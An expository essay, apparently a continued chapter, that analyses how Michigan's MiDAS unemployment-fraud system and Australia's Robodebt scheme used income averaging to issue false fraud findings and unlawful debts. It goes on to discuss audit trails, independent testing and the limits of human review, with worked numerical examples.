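1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. It averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned an equal share to every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.
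2. If the figures disagreed, it flagged the claimant's file for possible misrepresentation.
3. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to respond. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information.
4. It made a finding of fraud if the claimant chose certain answers. Failing to return the questionnaire had the same result, as the appeal judgment published by FindLaw explains.
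5. It issued a notice and began to collect the money, which could include intercepting tax refunds and taking part of the claimant's wages.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports that she has no wages. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter, which MiDAS spreads evenly:

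$6,000 / 13 ≈ $462 a week.

It now appears that she hid $462 in each of the seven weeks. If she is away when the questionnaire arrives, MiDAS finds her guilty of fraud without anyone having looked at her file.

The main failure was in deployment. The agency connected a program that needed weekly wages to records of quarterly wages, and used it to accuse and penalise people without anyone checking. Interpretation of the law also contributed, because fraud requires intent and an unanswered questionnaire is hardly evidence of that. The program was simple, and the district court in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". An engineer could have proved that it divided quarterly wages by 13 correctly and followed its decision tree every time.

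Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the findings in the first review were wrong. That figure became the best-known fact about MiDAS, but it covers only 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

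| How the original fraud finding came about | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | about 70% |

These percentages are shares of the people whom the agency penalised for fraud, not of everyone who claimed unemployment benefits. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had not intended to commit fraud but had received benefits they weren't entitled to, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing. In the other reversed cases, employers had reported wages that the claimants hadn't earned in the weeks they claimed for. The woman in the example would be one of these claimants. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, although it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

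Compensation took much longer. Michigan settled a suit on behalf of the United Auto Workers union and several claimants in early 2017, as Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported, and by that August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In a separate class action filed in 2015, claimants sought damages for the harm the accusations had caused. The state's highest court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), holding for the first time that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process if state law offered no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

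The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state had by then acknowledged it should have had a person check the computer's conclusions. The courts eventually held the state accountable, but some claimants had gone without their wages and tax refunds for years.

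### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2015 it began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, in which the department took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

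But a claimant's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight. She then stops work, correctly reports no income, and gets $600 in each of the other 13 fortnights. She is entitled to the full $7,800, so she owes nothing.

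Averaging gives her an income of $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been

$600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175,

so the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $425 a fortnight and send her a bill for 13 × $425 = $5,525.

The same calculation produces the same bill for two other people who also earned $26,000 in the year and received $7,800 in benefits, but who lied by reporting no income.

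| When the person earned the $26,000 | Debt by averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the fortnights without benefits | $5,525 | $0 |
| Evenly through the year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| Only in the fortnights on benefits | $5,525 | $7,800 |

Averaging gives the right result for the person with a steady income, but it produces a debt of thousands of dollars for an honest student and too small a debt for the worst cheat. A yearly total doesn't show which of the three a person is, however carefully the computer processes it. The department could have used the total as a reason to ask for payslips, but not as proof of a debt.

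Uneven incomes are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that the method works for people with stable earnings but fails for many who don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be harmed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. That is about A$2,000 each. The current government counts more than 500,000 victims in its statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

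### A faithful program with an unlawful policy

The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government ended it in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, then held 303 hours of hearings and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the preface to its findings. Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. According to the commission's published summary, averaging income as the department did was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

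Of the four steps, interpretation failed, because the department calculated debts using a rule that the statute did not allow. The software averaged as the department wanted, whereas in Colorado the programmers had misunderstood their instructions. Even if engineers had proved that the program followed the policy, the student's bill would still have been unlawful. If the department had also announced the averaging rule in advance, the scheme would have had full procedural regularity.

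The software made the damage worse because it carried out the unlawful policy exactly, for everyone whose file it processed. If officials had worked out each debt by hand, some would probably have noticed that a student's payslips stopped halfway through the year, and the policy would have affected fewer people.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues, who ran the Australian experiment in which three lawyers encoded the Copyright Act, use Robodebt in *Encoding legislation* (2023) to show why accurate encoding matters. They write that legal errors "inadvertently encoded" in the system led to hundreds of thousands of false debts. "Inadvertently" is hard to reconcile with evidence to the royal commission that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. A better method of translating law into code would not have helped much in this case, because such methods help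 people who want to follow the law.

The existing means of review also failed to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that an administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the department kept using the method until 2019. This is a problem for Kroll and colleagues' argument that designers should make systems reviewable so that courts can settle doubtful questions afterwards. A ruling on one claimant's debt protects other claimants only if the agency changes its policy or somebody can force it to.

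A class action led to a settlement, which The New Daily values at A$1.2 billion and Witt and colleagues at more than A$1.8 billion. The figures probably differ because they count refunds and cancelled debts differently. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration". Holmes considered a further compensation scheme too complex to set up and suggested higher welfare payments instead. But in September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a second claim by victims.

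### Logs, reasons and independent tests

Citron's article appeared years before MiDAS and Robodebt, but it proposes remedies for many of the failures they shared. She wants every system to keep an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each small decision, and who entered the facts. The agency could then give claimants proper reasons. She would make audit trails a legal requirement, since contractors may otherwise leave them out to save money.

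Such a record could have shown a cancer patient in Colorado that the system had refused her because of her savings, and her lawyer could have asked which law set that limit. In Michigan, the woman would have seen the mistake at once from a letter showing that the agency had divided her $6,000 by 13 weeks. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises state auditors' findings that the agency's actual notices were so poor that some people could not appeal in time.

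Logging the rule behind each decision is possible only if each decision follows an identifiable rule. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues report that one American state agency claimed its new AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

Citron also argues that when American courts decide which safeguards a claimant deserves, they should count the other people harmed by the same faulty rule, because software repeats its mistakes in a way that an individual official does not. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the claimant's interest, and the chance that an extra safeguard will prevent an error, against what the safeguard costs the government. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to trace a faulty rule that cost the claimant $2,000. A judge who looks only at this claimant will refuse to order the work. But if the rule has wrongly cost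 500 people $2,000 each, correcting it is worth $1 million.

Her most useful proposal is probably independent testing. Policy experts who did not build the system would write cases with known answers, including unusual ones, and the agency would run them before launch and after each change of policy. The agency might have to keep the cases secret so that a contractor couldn't write code just to pass them. A test about a patient with cervical cancer and some savings would have exposed the Colorado rule. A test about a claimant who earned all her money in the first six weeks of the year and then went on benefits would have exposed averaging in both Michigan and Australia.

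Citron also recommends publishing source code, letting the public comment on a system's design, and having people make decisions that need discretion. Openness would have helped in Colorado, where nobody outside the government could read the decision tables, but less so in Australia, where critics knew about averaging and objected to it for years.

Tests and published rules can show an agency that it is breaking the law, but they can't make it stop. *The Automated Administrative State* argues that scholars have mostly asked how automation can respect existing guarantees such as due process, and have neglected deeper criticism of how agencies are structured. Robodebt supports this argument, because no official had both the power and the will to end the scheme when the first tribunal ruled against income averaging.

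### Does human review work?

Governments often respond to these scandals by requiring a person to check the computer's decisions. Citron is sceptical of this remedy because caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised what their systems recommended, and enormous numbers of errors still got through. She attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Some studies found that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

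The three states' experience shows that human review can't guarantee compliance, but review may still have helped, because nobody knows how many errors the caseworkers caught. Citron thinks it can be improved. She cites research which found that people examined a computer's suggestions more critically after being trained about automation bias. She wants officials who hear appeals to receive this training and to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. But the research comes from a journal of aviation psychology, and a pilot has more reason to doubt an instrument than a caseworker with a long queue has to doubt a benefit calculation.

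The best figures come from Michigan, where the final review reversed 85 per cent of the findings that the computer made alone and 44 per cent of those that also went to an investigator. The lower rate does not establish that investigators roughly halved the errors, since they may have done much better or had no effect.

Suppose first that both groups of accusations were equally bad to begin with. Out of every 1,000 accusations that reached an investigator, 850 would have been false and 150 true. If the investigators upheld all the true accusations and 118 of the false ones, the share of false findings among those they upheld would be

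118 / (118 + 150) ≈ 44 per cent.

The investigators would then have rejected 732 of the 850 false accusations, or 86 per cent, which is a good record. But if the agency instead sent them cases with stronger evidence, and only 44 per cent of those accusations were false, they could have approved every one without reading the file and the final figures would be the same. We can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth without knowing how many accusations the investigators rejected, and the agency's figures cover only the people it penalised.

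On either assumption, more than four in ten of the findings that investigators had been involved in were overturned. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter. The staff had evidently accepted the computer's method as well as its finding of fraud. Even a careful check that $6,000 divided by 13 weeks is $462 would not reveal a flaw in the method.

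Another 15 per cent of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. This suggests that reviewers need access to facts the computer doesn't have, and time to consider them. Having a person in the process is little help if the form has no room for such facts. *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes a case in Arkansas where an assessor had to record whether a patient in a care programme had any foot problems, and entered that there were none because the patient was an amputee (*When is automated decision making legitimate?*).

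Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, but complaints continued. A lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2021) that people called every day with problems like the earlier ones. One woman said the agency had cleared her of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an old debt. These individual accounts can't show whether false accusations had become rarer.

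Appeals have a better record, at least for the people who make them. Michigan's auditors found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of the appeals they examined. People who know they are innocent are presumably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 92 per cent of all findings were false. An appeal gives claimants an independent judge and a chance to present new facts, both of which the agency's own procedure lacked.

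Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while in 62,784 others the person never appealed, so only about 7 per cent of these cases were decided on appeal. The agency itself later reversed roughly 44,000 of the findings that were never appealed.
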